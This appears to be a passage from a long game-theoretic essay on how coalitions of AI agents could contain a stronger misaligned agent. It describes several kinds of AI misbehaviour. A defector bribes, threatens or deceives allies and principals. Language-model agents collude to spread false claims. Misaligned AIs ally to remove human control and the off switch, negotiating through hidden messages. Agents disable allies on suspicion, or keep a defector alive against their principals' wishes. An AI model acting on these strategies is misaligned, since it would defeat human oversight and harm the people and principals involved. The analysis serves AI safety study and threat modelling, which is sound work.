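With equal shares, everyone prefers the winning group with the fewest members, so D wins with one partner and the other two agents get nothing. If the partner is A, this is core-stable, because A would lose by returning to B and C, and D would gain nothing by replacing A with B. With proportional shares, everyone prefers the winning group with the least total strength, which is A, B and C. Each of them gets more in this group than they could with D, because a strong partner takes a large share. Whether D is contained therefore depends on the sharing rule, even though the agents are equally selfish and agree on how to rank the groups under each rule.

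Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez showed that a weaker condition than a common ranking is enough to guarantee a core-stable partition. *On top coalitions, common rankings, and semistrict core stability* (Dimitrov, 2005) defines this condition as requiring every set of agents to contain a *top coalition*, a group that each member likes at least as much as any other group it could form within the set. This suits containment better, because D is unlikely to share a ranking with its opponents. If A, B and C all like their own alliance best, it is a top coalition whatever D prefers, and the partition that leaves D alone is core-stable.

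Dimitrov also points out that neither condition rules out a milder kind of instability, in which some members of a new group gain and the others are no worse off. Equal shares have this problem. D gets half with any partner, so it loses nothing by dropping A for B, and A keeps its place only if D chooses not to switch.

Pycia found that when any three agents can form a group and preferences can vary widely with the situation, a stable partition exists in every situation if and only if any two agents always agree on how to rank the groups they would both belong to, leaving aside the group of everyone. Shared-goal agents meet this condition automatically, but agents with separate principals may not, since A's principal might welcome C as an ally while B's principal regards C's principal as its main competitor. Pycia adds that some worthwhile groups may never form because a strong bargainer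 cannot commit to rewarding a weaker one properly, a problem C might have in recruiting A.

### An experiment with language models

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applied hedonic games to agents based on large language models. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, had to form teams to answer math, factual and logic questions. Each agent had a score for each of the three skills. A team's value was its highest score in each skill, averaged across the three, minus a coordination penalty that grew faster than the number of members. Each member's payoff was an equal share of this value.

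In each round the agents considered whether to stay in their team or move, and one agent moved. A run ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The experiment had 2,400 runs, 400 for each of six methods of choosing.

The paper defines three kinds of stability but measures only one. A partition is *Nash-stable* if no single agent would rather join another group or be alone. It is *individually stable* if every agent that would like to move would make some member of its new group worse off. Core stability concerns moves by whole groups. For example, when D has won with A in the prize game with equal shares, B would rather join them and get a third of the prize than get nothing, so the partition isn't Nash-stable. But A and D would each drop from a half to a third, so the partition is individually stable, as well as core-stable.

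In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 28.3% of runs ended in a Nash-stable partition when agents were assigned to teams at random. The share rose to 41.8% when the agents were asked for their preferences, 58.4% when they were asked to reason step by step, and 73.2% when instructions led them through each team's skills, likely performance and coordination costs. With those instructions, stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Teams drawn from all three models were also stable less often than those drawn only from Claude (81.2%) or GPT-4 (78.5%), though they answered more questions correctly. This suggests that a coalition of varied models could be harder to hold together, even if it may also be harder to disable with one attack.

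These figures are weaker evidence than they look. To test for stability, the experimenters asked the agents again whether they wanted to move, so an agent that consistently misjudged its interests would still count as stable. The agents do seem to have misjudged their interests. According to the paper's formula and skill scores, each agent would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but at most about 0.19 in any pair, and less in larger teams. Agents that followed their payoffs would all have worked alone, yet with the special instructions the average team had 2.1 members. The experiment mostly measured how consistently the agents answered the same kind of question. Guo and colleagues also emphasise consistency, and found that stability rose almost linearly with it.

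The paper also proves that a stable partition must exist under certain conditions, but these agents don't meet them. The proof requires agents to notice payoff differences about a quarter the size of the smallest ones these agents could reliably detect. The models date from 2024, and the paper predicts that newer ones will be more consistent, which seems likely. But nobody in this experiment was trying to break up a team, and no team had an opponent.

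### Containment as a public good

In a hedonic game, agents care only about their own group, and in the prize game the losers get nothing, so every agent wants to be in the winning coalition. Containment may reverse this, because once A, B and C have shut down D, every other agent on the network is safe from it, including those that did nothing to help. Containment is then a *public good*, meaning that no agent can be excluded from the benefit and one agent's benefit doesn't reduce another's, so an agent does best when the coalition succeeds without it.

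The economist Claude d'Aspremont and co-authors set out two conditions for stability in such a case. They were studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, from which firms outside the cartel also profit. Suppose that a coalition has *n* members:

- It is *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving: a member's payoff with *n* members is at least as high as an outsider's with *n* − 1.
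- It is *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining: an outsider's payoff with *n* members is at least as high as a member's with *n* + 1.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied this problem for countries that share a resource such as the climate. No third party can enforce a treaty between them, so each country has to find it worthwhile to sign and to remain. In a common approach described by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the signatories do whatever is best for them as a group, while each of the other countries does what is best for itself. Barrett concluded that when many countries share the resource, treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

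A simple model shows why. Suppose that an agent loses 1 by acting and that its action gives every agent, including itself, 0.4. No agent will act alone. Two members acting together would each get 0.8 but lose 1, so they won't act either. Three would each get 1.2 and come out 0.2 ahead. If one of the three left, the other two would stop and the leaver would lose its 0.2, so a coalition of three is internally stable. A fourth agent already gets 1.2 without acting and would come out only 0.6 ahead as a member, so it stays out. With a hundred agents, three act and 97 stay out, although each agent would come out 39 ahead if they all acted.

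The stable coalition in this model is always the smallest one that finds it worthwhile to act. It can be large only if each member's action does little for the others, in which case the members gain almost nothing. A later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), uses a game in which each country does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all cooperated. It proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but depending on the problem, "small" can mean fewer than three or 200 or more.

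### A quorum of three and a fourth agent

Free-riding is riskier in containment than in pollution control, because an agent that leaves the coalition may lose the whole benefit. Every country that cuts its emissions helps a little, but if two agents attack D when three are needed, their effort is wasted.

Suppose that taking part lowers an agent's payoff by 1, that successful containment raises every agent's payoff by 4 whether or not it took part, and that the quorum is three. If A, B and C all join, each gets 4 − 1 = 3. If one of them leaves, containment fails and the agent that left gets 0. The coalition is therefore internally stable without promises or threats.

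A fourth aligned agent, E, gets 4 by staying out and 3 by joining if A, B and C have already joined, so it stays out. A coalition of all four isn't internally stable, because any member would gain 1 by leaving. So exactly three agents will take part, but nothing determines which three. Each of the four would like to be the one that stays out, and if two of them hold back, hoping the others will join, D wins.

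A coalition with no member to spare is also fragile. Suppose each participating agent has a 10% chance of failing, for instance because D disables it, and containment still needs three working agents. The table shows what E's help would be worth.

| | A, B and C join | E joins too |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of containment | 73% | 95% |
| E's expected payoff | 2.92 | 2.79 |
| Total for all four agents | 8.66 | 11.16 |

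E would cut the risk of failure from 27% to 5% by joining. This improvement is worth 0.87 to E, slightly less than the cost of 1, so E still stays out. The same improvement is worth 3.5 to the four agents together.

Shared-goal agents would not make this mistake. Each cares about the total, so E joins if some of the others may fail. If none of them can fail, a fourth member would only waste 1, so E stays out, and no agent minds which of them stays out. They still have to learn who is joining, and they can fail through misunderstanding, as X and Y could.

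When agents have separate principals, good alignment doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. E's principal is better off if E stays out, so the more faithfully E serves its principal, the more firmly it will refuse to join. E is free-riding on its principal's behalf, which involves no lying or rule-breaking, so training an agent to be honest and obey the law would not prevent it.

E's principal could compensate the three agents that took part by giving each of them 0.25. All four would then end up with 3.25, and they would have less reason to argue over who stayed out. But this only works if E's principal can't wait until D is gone and then withhold the transfer.

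The members could also keep some benefits for themselves. Social scientists call a reward that only contributors receive a *selective incentive*, and Oliver's experiment tested the effect of such incentives. Members might, for example, share their records of D's methods only with each other. If the records were worth more than 1 to E, it would join. But an outsider without the records is easier for D to take over, and every machine D captures makes it stronger.

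## Coalitions that hold without binding promises

Suppose A, B and C have shut D out of the network and agreed how to divide what they won. A and B have a combined strength of 7 and C has only 5, so they could then throw C out and split its share, and no court or contract would stop them. The theory of the core avoids this problem by assuming that coalition members can make binding agreements. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) studied which coalitions last without such agreements. They had juntas and dictatorships in mind, and published a later version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

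Their answer depends on A looking one step further ahead. If C were gone, A would be alone with B, which is stronger and could throw A out in turn. A therefore does better to leave C where it is, which protects C even without a promise.

### Power, winning and self-enforcement

In the model each agent *i* has a power γᵢ, which plays the part of strength in the four-agent example, and a group's power γ(*X*) is the sum of its members' powers. A fixed prize goes to the last coalition standing. Its members divide the prize in proportion to their power, and everyone else gets nothing. A part *Y* of a group *X* is *winning* within *X* if it holds more than a fraction α of the group's power:

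γ(*Y*) > αγ(*X*), where ½ ≤ α < 1

Majority rule means α = ½. A winning part can eliminate the rest of the group for good, and may then split again. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller part of it is both winning within it and self-enforcing itself. The definition refers to itself but isn't circular, because it always refers to a smaller group and the smallest groups are single agents. The *ultimate ruling coalition* is the one left when the eliminations stop. Three steps find it:

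1. Every single agent is self-enforcing, since it has no smaller part.
2. Check the pairs, then the groups of three, and so on. A group is self-enforcing unless it contains a smaller self-enforcing group with more than α of its power.
3. Among the self-enforcing groups with more than α of everyone's power, the one with the least total power rules.

The third step follows from how the winners divide the prize. Any two groups that each hold more than half of the power have a member in common, and that member gets a larger share in the group with less total power. Barring ties, there is only one ruling coalition. Acemoglu and colleagues derived it both from a set of axioms and from a bargaining game in which agents propose coalitions, vote, eliminate the outsiders and begin again.

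### Why the three weaker agents can trust one another

Under majority rule, no pair of agents with unequal power is self-enforcing, because the stronger one holds more than half of the pair's power. The table lists the larger groups that A, B, C and D can form.

| Group | Total power | Self-enforcing part that could take over | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | None: any pair has a majority, but no pair is self-enforcing | Yes |
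| A, B and D | 17 | D, with 10 | No |
| A, C and D | 18 | D, with 10 | No |
| B, C and D | 19 | D, with 10 | No |
| All four | 22 | A, B and C, with 12 | No |

A, B and C therefore rule, and D, the strongest agent, gets nothing. When the four could make binding agreements about how to share a prize, D could always break up the other three by offering one of them a better share. Without binding agreements, such an offer is worthless because D could break its promise. If A and D won together, for example, D would hold 10 of their 13 units of power and could keep the whole prize.

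D gets nothing with a power of 10, and the result is the same for any power between 5 and 12. Above 12, D has a majority by itself and takes the whole prize. If D had a power of only 4.5, it would be one of the three weakest agents. It would rule with A and B, without C, and take 39% of the prize. More power can therefore hurt an agent, because the others will not ally with one that could later dismiss them.

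Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, illustrate the model with the struggle to succeed Stalin, using the same four strengths and adding a fifth. They give Stalin a power of 20, Beria 10, Bulganin 5, Malenkov 4 and Khrushchev 3. The five form a self-enforcing coalition, but without Stalin the other four do not, and the three weakest eliminate Beria. Egorov and Sonin chose these numbers to fit the story, so the example illustrates the model but doesn't test it. The real trio also broke up: Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and Khrushchev took it from Bulganin in 1958. A self-enforcing coalition holds only while its members' relative strengths last, and an AI agent's strength may change with its next upgrade.

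### When the strongest agent keeps its place

Suppose four agents have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The three weaker agents have a combined power of 13 and could beat the strongest. But the agent with 7 outweighs the other two, who have 6 together, and would throw them out after the victory, so those two have no reason to help. The agents with 4, 7 and 10 form a self-enforcing group, since none of them outweighs the other two. They rule and expel the weakest agent.

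Strengthening one member of an alliance can therefore break it up. Suppose C's principal upgrades C from 5 to 8. The alliance's total rises from 12 to 15, against D's 10, but C now outweighs A and B together, so they can no longer trust it. By the three steps above, the ruling coalition becomes A, C and D, with B left out. In this model, three weaker agents can contain a stronger one only if they outweigh it together and none of them outweighs the other two.

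With more agents there are more cases to check, but Acemoglu and colleagues found a condition, Proposition 6 of the 2008 article, that settles many of them. Number the agents from weakest to strongest, 1 to *n*. If

α/(1 − α) × (γ₂ + … + γₙ₋₁) < γₙ < α/(1 − α) × (γ₁ + … + γₙ₋₁),

then either all the agents stay together or the ruling coalition excludes the strongest. The upper limit means that the strongest agent can't win alone. The lower limit means that it would dominate any smaller coalition that it joined, even one that lacked only the weakest agent, so nobody will form such a coalition with it.

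Under majority rule the fraction α/(1 − α) equals 1. When the others are A, B and C, the range runs from 9 to 12, which includes D's 10. Stalin's 20 also lies inside his range, from 19 to 22, but in that case everyone stayed. So the condition rules out a partial coalition led by the strongest agent, but it does not guarantee that the others will contain that agent. When the others have 2, 4 and 7, the range runs from 11 to 13, and an agent with 10 falls below it and keeps its place in the coalition. If that agent grew to 11.5, no three of the four could trust one another, and all four would share the prize.

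### Newcomers, casualties and voting rules

Under majority rule without ties, a self-enforcing coalition always stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses one member. When a member joins, either the newcomer or the original group must hold more than half of the enlarged group's power. Each is self-enforcing on its own, so whichever holds the majority can exclude the other. When a member leaves, the remaining group can't be self-enforcing either, because adding the member back would then produce a coalition that isn't self-enforcing, and the original coalition was.

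This makes D harder to contain, because a spare member makes a coalition much more likely to survive D's attacks. Suppose a fourth aligned agent, E, arrives with a strength of 4.5. B, C and E now have 13.5 of the total of 26.5, enough to win without A, and they form the ruling coalition. A therefore has a strong reason to oppose recruiting E. Losing a member is also a problem, because if D disables C before A and B can defeat D, A is left alone with B.

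If the agents have nearly equal power, the ruling coalition can only have 1, 3, 7, 15 or another number of members one less than a power of two. A group of four, five or six is unstable because three of its members can seize control and then hold together. A group of seven is stable because three members are not a majority and no group of four, five or six would last. Egorov and Sonin show that the sizes become 1, 2, 4 and 8 when the agents' votes are *exactly* equal. Neither member of an equal pair can outvote the other, so any two members of a trio can safely expel the third. Three identical copies of an AI agent would therefore be unstable if each wanted the prize for itself, while three agents of slightly different strength would be stable. The prediction is hard to rely on because such a small difference in strength changes it so much.

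A stricter voting rule can shrink the coalition. Suppose expelling the rest takes more than 58% of the power. B has only 57% of the power that A and B hold together, so A is safe with B. The two have 58.3% of the power of A, B and C, so they can expel C and trust each other afterwards. The change is worse with D included, because A, B and C hold only 55% of the total power and cannot expel D. The ruling coalition becomes A, C and D, so D gains from a rule meant to make expulsion harder. For A, B and C by themselves, a threshold of 75% or more restores stability, because no pair can then expel the third. If the companies that run a network let agents vote to revoke one another's access, they would need to check the power shares of possible coalitions before choosing a threshold.

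### Why unreliable partners help

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) had already developed a similar idea for games in general. It considers players who can discuss their plans freely but can't make binding promises. In this setting, an ordinary Nash equilibrium is too weak a test of an agreement, because two or more players might still arrange a change that benefits each of them.

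The mathematician Robert Aumann had proposed a stricter test in 1959, the *strong Nash equilibrium*, in which no group of players can gain by changing their choices together. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that this test is too strict because an agreement must withstand even changes that some of the players making them would then abandon. A *coalition-proof* equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing changes. A change is self-enforcing if no smaller group of the players who made it could gain by a further self-enforcing change.

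The agreement among A, B and C fails Aumann's test because A and B would both gain by expelling C and keeping to their new bargain, but it passes the coalition-proof test because B would break that bargain. The core also excludes any agreement that a group could improve on by keeping to a new bargain, so it is empty when any two of the three can take the prize from the third. The three-way coalition can still be stable if no pair can bind itself to a division of the prize. Binding promises could therefore make containment harder. A and B would expel C if they could bind themselves, and A might join D if D could guarantee it half of the prize.

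In both approaches, once A and B break with C, only A and B can take part in any further break. That makes sense if C no longer exists. But if A and B have only locked C out, A could invite it back to help against B, which neither approach allows for.

*Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people see the danger of a partner who is too strong. At Wuhan University, 240 participants played in groups of four, with one strong player and three weak ones competing for a prize. Each weak player had 4 votes and the strong one had 7 or 9. The strong player could win with one weak partner, or the three weak players could win together.

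In some sessions, the players voted on a coalition and a binding division of the prize at the same time. In others, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize later, by a vote that needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. Under that rule, a strong player with 9 votes could dictate the division to a single weak partner with 4 votes, but a strong player with 7 votes could not.

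With binding agreements, the player with 9 votes got into the winning coalition about 95% of the time. When players divided the prize only after forming a coalition, this fell to 49%, compared with 93% for a strong player with 7 votes. The 9-vote player's average share of the prize also halved, from 64% to 32%. Letting players send messages about how they meant to divide the prize didn't help. Players with 9 votes asked for an average of 49% of the prize in their messages, but demanded 70% once they were in a coalition.

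This partly supports the main prediction, that weak players avoid a partner who could exploit them. The three weak players combined in about half of the successful coalitions, but in 37% one of them still joined the player with 9 votes. That weak player received 26% of the prize on average, when it could have had a third by siding with the other two. Betrayal was also milder in the experiment than in the model, since the players who lost out returned in the next round. The two-thirds rule was designed to give the strong player a decisive advantage in pairs, so the result shows how people respond to that advantage, not how often it arises.

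For evidence from outside the laboratory, Egorov and Sonin cite research on African governments by Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, who found fairly large ruling coalitions with roughly proportional representation of ethnic groups. That fits a model in which the winners do not always shrink to the smallest possible group, but it also fits the simpler explanation that leaders include more groups to avoid rebellions.

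Agents that interact repeatedly can also hold a coalition together because those who take more than their share now may lose later. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) analyses groups that divide a dollar in every period. If the players care enough about the future, almost any division can last, including an equal one. But if members can pay one another secretly, a winning coalition takes the whole dollar in every period, however patient the players are. This matters because AI agents can transfer money, access or computing time without their principals noticing. The analysis also assumes that every player remains able to retaliate, but an agent can't retaliate if its former allies have deleted it.

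### What is left of the problem when the agents are aligned

Members of these coalitions expel one another because each wants a larger share of a fixed prize. Aligned agents need not have that motive, even if dictators do.

Agents that share a goal have no motive to expel one another. If A and B expelled C, they would gain control of resources that C would have used for the same purpose, and they would lose C's help. Their coalition therefore holds whatever their relative strengths, even if A and B are able to expel C. Such agents are close to the players in *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), where a coalition that has signed an agreement acts as a single player. That paper fixes the division of the gains at signing and leaves out internal politics. This would be a risky simplification for agents with separate principals, and according to the paper, allowing renegotiation would probably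 change its results about which coalitions form.

However, shared goals among only some of the members can do harm. Suppose A and B work for one company and C for another, and the agents care only about the prize. A and B now trust each other completely, so they act like a single agent with a strength of 7. C, which has 5, won't join them because they could expel it without worrying about what follows. Neither C nor the pair can trust D, which is stronger than either, with 10. The three-step rule now gives a ruling coalition of everyone, in which D keeps 45% of the prize. When A and B distrusted each other, C was safe with them and the three could shut D out. A network with many copies of one company's model and a few outsiders might have this problem.

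The model best fits agents with separate principals, although how well it fits depends on what they win. Customers, computing time and captured machines can be prizes in the model's sense, so an agent that faithfully serves its principal may expel an ally for the principal's benefit. Safety from D is not such a prize, because expelling C doesn't make A's principal any safer. The principals could remove much of the temptation to expel allies by agreeing to return whatever D stole to its owners.

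A defector that still exists also deters the coalition's members from turning on each other. The model eliminates losers permanently, but A, B and C may only have locked D out. If A and B expel C, they have a strength of 7 against D's 10 and may lose everything. The upgraded C, with a strength of 8, could overpower A and B, but it too needs its allies to keep D out. The alliance is then safe until someone destroys D. The weaker members might therefore prefer to keep D locked up, even if their principals wanted it destroyed, and that would leave D a chance to escape.

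The third motive is fear that an ally is misaligned. It can divide agents with identical goals if they cannot tell that their goals match, even when there is no prize to gain from expelling an ally. Suppose A thinks that B is misaligned with probability *p*. Keeping a misaligned B would cause a loss of *L*, and expelling a harmless B would lose help worth *K*. A should want B out if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*K*. If *L* is ten times *K*, a suspicion of just over 9% is enough.

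Suspicion also weakens the restraint that keeps the three together. A doesn't expel C because it fears being left alone with B. If A trusts B and suspects only C, it no longer has that fear to restrain it. B may reason the same way. If C sees this coming, it may act first, and an agent that strikes first to protect its principal will look to the others much like a defector.

Later work by Egorov and Sonin suggests that such a purge could lead to others. In their 2015 model, which they summarise in the 2026 survey, two rivals fight for power, and the winner either kills the loser or spares it and risks a rematch. In one equilibrium, every winner spares the loser. In another, winners kill rivals who have killed before, because they expect no mercy if such a rival returns to power. A leader who has killed once also has less to lose by killing again. An agent that disables an ally on suspicion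 acquires the same kind of record, even if the suspicion was correct, and its remaining allies have to decide whether they are safer without it.

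## How a stronger defector splits a coalition or builds its own

The coalitions described so far break up because of their members' ambitions or suspicions, but D can also break one up on purpose. If strengths add, D is stronger than any two of A, B and C combined, so it can *divide and rule* by aiming an offer or a threat at just one of them.

In 2004 the economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier used divide-and-rule to explain how kleptocrats stay in power. In their model, two groups of producers could together depose a ruler who robs them both. If one group proposes a revolt, the ruler taxes that group at a punitive rate and offers the proceeds to the other group for staying loyal. Each group foresees this, so neither proposes a revolt, and the ruler never has to pay. The strategy works better when the ruler has other income, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, and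 when the groups care little about the future. An AI agent that calls for help against D runs the same risk as the group that proposes the revolt, and D could use stolen money and machines to buy the other agents' loyalty.

### What it costs to buy a member

In the earlier example of containment as a public good, containment needs a quorum of three. A, B and C each give up 1 to join and gain 4 if containment succeeds, for a net gain of 3. An agent that leaves gets 0, so D can win over any one of them by offering slightly more than 3.

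With a fourth aligned agent, E, D has to keep two agents out of the coalition, which costs slightly more than 6. E raises the price even if it was planning to stay out, because it would gain by replacing a member that D had bought, provided it notices the vacancy in time. In general, with *n* aligned agents and a quorum of *q*, D must buy *n* − *q* + 1 of them. With ten agents and a quorum of three, D must buy eight, for a total of 24.

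The defector may be able to avoid paying anything. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) describes a developer who wants three neighbours to sell their shared green space for a very low price. Each neighbour would lose an amount θ from the sale, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour slightly more than θ for a "yes" vote, but only if that vote is decisive. A neighbour with the decisive vote gains by voting "yes", because the payment is larger than the loss, and otherwise a neighbour's vote doesn't change the result. Each therefore does at least as well by voting "yes", whatever the others do. All three vote "yes", so no vote is decisive and the developer pays nothing.

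D can use the same trick on A, B and C by promising slightly more than 3 to any agent that is the *only* one to stay out. If the other two join, an agent gets slightly more by staying out than by joining. If either of them stays out, containment will fail anyway, and an agent that joins wastes 1. So all three stay out, and D owes them nothing. With E, D would promise the same amount to any agent that stays out while exactly two others join.

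| D's offer | A, B and C | A, B, C and E |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for staying out, whatever the others do | Just over 3 | Just over 6 |
| Payment for staying out only if that is decisive | 0 | 0 |

In Dal Bó's model, the trick fails only if the developer needs every vote. Here, it would fail only if any single agent could contain D, and D is far too strong for that.

The trick works only if the agents believe D's promises. With four agents, D would owe two payments if exactly two stayed out, so the agents must believe it could pay 6 in total, even though it expects to pay nothing. Dal Bó notes that a briber may therefore save money by looking rich. Agents may not believe a defector that has broken every other rule, unless it can hand the money to a trusted third party beforehand.

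Dal Bó also examines several defences. Discussing the offer and promising to resist it doesn't help, because each member still does better by giving in. A binding agreement helps if it makes those who give in compensate those who don't. Hiding the votes forces the briber to pay the full price again, because it can no longer tell whose vote was decisive. Having enough members who can't be bribed also helps. In the four-agent example, three such members make D's offers useless, but two don't.

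Agents that share a goal are much harder to bribe. The free bribe works because each agent ignores how its choice reduces the others' payoffs. Suppose instead that A, B and C care about their total payoff, and a payment to any of them counts towards it. If all three join, the total is 9. If A stays out while B and C join, the total is −2 plus D's payment, so D would have to offer more than 11. D would also have to pay it, because B and C would not forfeit the payment by staying out as well.

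### Who sees the offers

Segal and Whinston described a similar strategy in markets in 2000. A new firm may need a minimum number of customers to survive, much as containment needs a quorum. The established firm can pay just enough customers to sign exclusive contracts, keep the rival out, and recover the money by overcharging everyone else. D could likewise pay A out of what it expects to take from B and C. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) replied in *Naked Exclusion* that such contracts are normally too expensive to be worthwhile, except under limited conditions.

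*Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier's laboratory experiment on this problem, found that letting buyers talk to one another weakened a seller that had to make them all the same offer. Exclusion was more common when the seller could make different offers, and sellers then used divide-and-conquer offers more often if the buyers could talk. Making the offers secret reduced the seller's power to exclude profitably.

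A briber may therefore want others to know about its offers. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. The paper's model suggests why this might work. If a briber openly approaches more voters than it needs, each voter thinks its vote is less likely to matter and accepts a smaller bribe. A rumour that B has already joined D, whether or not it is true, could likewise lead A to accept a smaller bribe.

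### What can move an aligned agent

D may be able to bribe an agent's principal even if the agent wants nothing for itself. Dal Bó warns that a government can win over legislators by promising public projects to the people they represent, who will then not punish them for a bad vote. D could make a similar offer to A's principal. If the principal accepted and told A to stand aside, A's alignment would lead it to obey. Protecting the agents from corruption is therefore not enough if D can reach their principals.

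Threatening A's principal may take less from D than bribing A, since D gives up nothing if the threat works. Suppose B and C won't attack without A, and that the three agents' strengths add, giving them a 12/22 chance of winning. Joining is then worth 4 × 12/22 − 1, or about 1.2, to A. Now suppose D threatens to inflict a loss *L* on A's principal if D wins. A does better to stay out when 10/22 × *L* is more than the value of joining, which happens when *L* is above about 2.6. If the coalition had a 90% chance of winning, *L* would have to be above 26. Threats therefore work best against coalitions that were already likely to lose. The same is true of bribes, because the bribe needed to keep A out falls from 3 to about 1.2 when its side has only a 12/22 chance.

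D could also lie to persuade A that C is the real defector, or that shutting down a certain server would harm A's principal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested such deception among language-model agents that were supposed to cooperate. Colluding agents tried three persuasion tactics on the others, and presenting bad choices as helpful advice was the most consistently effective. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired, because the colluders all went after the same task.

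In a meeting-scheduling task, several agents repeated a false claim about one victim, such as that it was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it, though the group's overall performance suffered less. But if a coalition needs all of A, B and C, one false belief in one of them may be enough to stop it.

### Joining the stronger side

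An agent that D has neither bribed nor deceived may still join D. Scholars of international relations call this *bandwagoning*, and call combining against the stronger side *balancing*. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states tend to balance, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Stephen Walt refined this in 1987, arguing that states balance against threats, which depend on distance, offensive capability and apparent intentions as well as on power. He found balancing much more common than bandwagoning in the Middle East, but expected states to bandwagon if they are very weak or have no allies within reach.

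In Robert Powell's formal models, published in 1999, a state that joins the stronger side is more likely to win but has a weaker position afterwards. Even so, joining the stronger side (bandwagoning) or waiting is often a better choice than joining the weaker side.

The four-agent example shows how close the decision can be. Suppose that C must choose a side and that the winners divide a prize in proportion to strength. If C balances by joining A and B, it has a 12/22 chance of winning and would get 5/12 of the prize. If it bandwagons by joining D, it has a 15/22 chance and would get 5/15. Both choices have an expected value of 5/22 of the prize, or about 23%. Under the square law, balancing is worth 33% and bandwagoning 23%. If poor coordination wastes a fifth of the strength of A, B and C, balancing is worth 20%.

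These figures assume that D keeps its word. An agent should balance against D if it expects D to turn on its partner later, but join D if it looks only at who is likely to win. Language models playing the board game Diplomacy have sometimes yielded to stronger players, as a later section discusses.

### What the weak expect if they give in

Whether resistance is worthwhile also depends on what D would do if nobody stopped it. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a misaligned superintelligence that wants resources may leave people with substantial resources out of self-interest. Thompson first assumes that people can punish theft, then removes their protections one at a time.

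If people can't punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival AI, taking too much drives them away. If they can't leave, the AI still has a reason to hold back, because people with nothing left stop producing. Suppose that it gets *S* by taking everything today and only *s* in each later period, or *T* in every period by taxing moderately, where *S* > *T* > *s*. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value it places today on receiving 1 in the next period. Taxing is worth *T*/(1 − δ) in total, and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI will tax if

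δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 10, *T* = 3 and *s* = 1, the AI will tax if δ is at least 7/9, or about 0.78. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

In the harshest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, so the AI may pay them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only when people can't punish the AI, people can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

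The argument is useful against the assumption that power and misalignment always lead to ruin, but it relies on people's work remaining valuable. Thompson defends this with *comparative advantage*. Even an AI that is better at everything may leave simple work to people and use its own time for harder problems. But people also use land, energy and materials. If machines could use these to produce as much as the AI would have collected in tax, *s* would be at least as high as *T*, and the inequality would fail however patient the AI was. Thompson acknowledges that the protection from rivals also disappears if the AIs collude.

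Resistance can make D less patient. If D thinks it has a 30% chance of being contained in each period, it can't value the next period at more than 0.7 of the current one, which is below the 0.78 it needs to prefer taxing to plunder. So a coalition that is too weak to win may provoke D to plunder. Expecting mild treatment can also prevent the coalition from forming. If A expects to lose only 1 under D's rule instead of 4, containment is worth no more to A than what it gives up by taking part. D therefore gains from promising moderation even if it doesn't intend to keep the promise.

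### Would misaligned AIs ally against people?

D may also find partners that are misaligned themselves. Some people hope to play such AIs off against one another, since AIs that don't share our goals probably don't share each other's. The argument that they would ally against us instead has four premises:

1. People control things that each AI wants, including the switch that turns it off.
2. The AIs would all do better by removing human control and dividing the gains than by fighting each other or siding with people.
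3. They can make agreements with one another that hold.
4. People can't join those agreements on equal terms.

Two AIs can both gain from cooperating even if their goals differ. Suppose each values controlling the future at 1 and everything else at 0, and people will switch both off unless they cooperate. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5 instead of 0. Yudkowsky argues that only AIs with almost exactly opposite goals would refuse such a deal. But an AI may also be able to report the plot for a reward. If a takeover has a 20% chance of success, joining it is worth only 0.1, and any reward worth more than that should tempt the AI to side with people.

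The claim that their agreements would hold is more speculative. Very capable AIs might read each other's code, predict each other because they reason alike, or jointly build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. They might also negotiate through messages hidden in ordinary text. If they can do none of this, they may expel one another, as the juntas do in the earlier model.

People might be left out of deals between AIs simply because they negotiate slowly and can't check an AI's values. Rival colonial powers hated each other but still made deals at the expense of the peoples they colonised, whom they understood less well and spoke to less often. They also fought many wars against each other, in which local peoples chose sides and some did much better than others. This history gives people reason to worry about being excluded from negotiations, but it doesn't show that the strong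 will always unite.

The opposing argument holds that the natural coalition is one of partly aligned AIs:

1. AIs with unrelated goals compete for the same resources, so an alliance between them lasts only until one can overpower the others.
2. Training is unlikely to fail completely every time, so some AIs will care about people to some extent.
3. These AIs have part of their goals in common and differ in their errors, so a compromise between them should suit people better than what any one of them wants.
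4. If AIs can verify each other's goals, the partly aligned ones can find one another.

The Allies of the Second World War are a weak precedent for this coalition, although its supporters make the comparison. The Soviet Union did much of the fighting that defeated Germany, but it was not a democracy and had started the war with a pact with Germany. The alliance is better evidence that a common threat can unite powers with very different aims.

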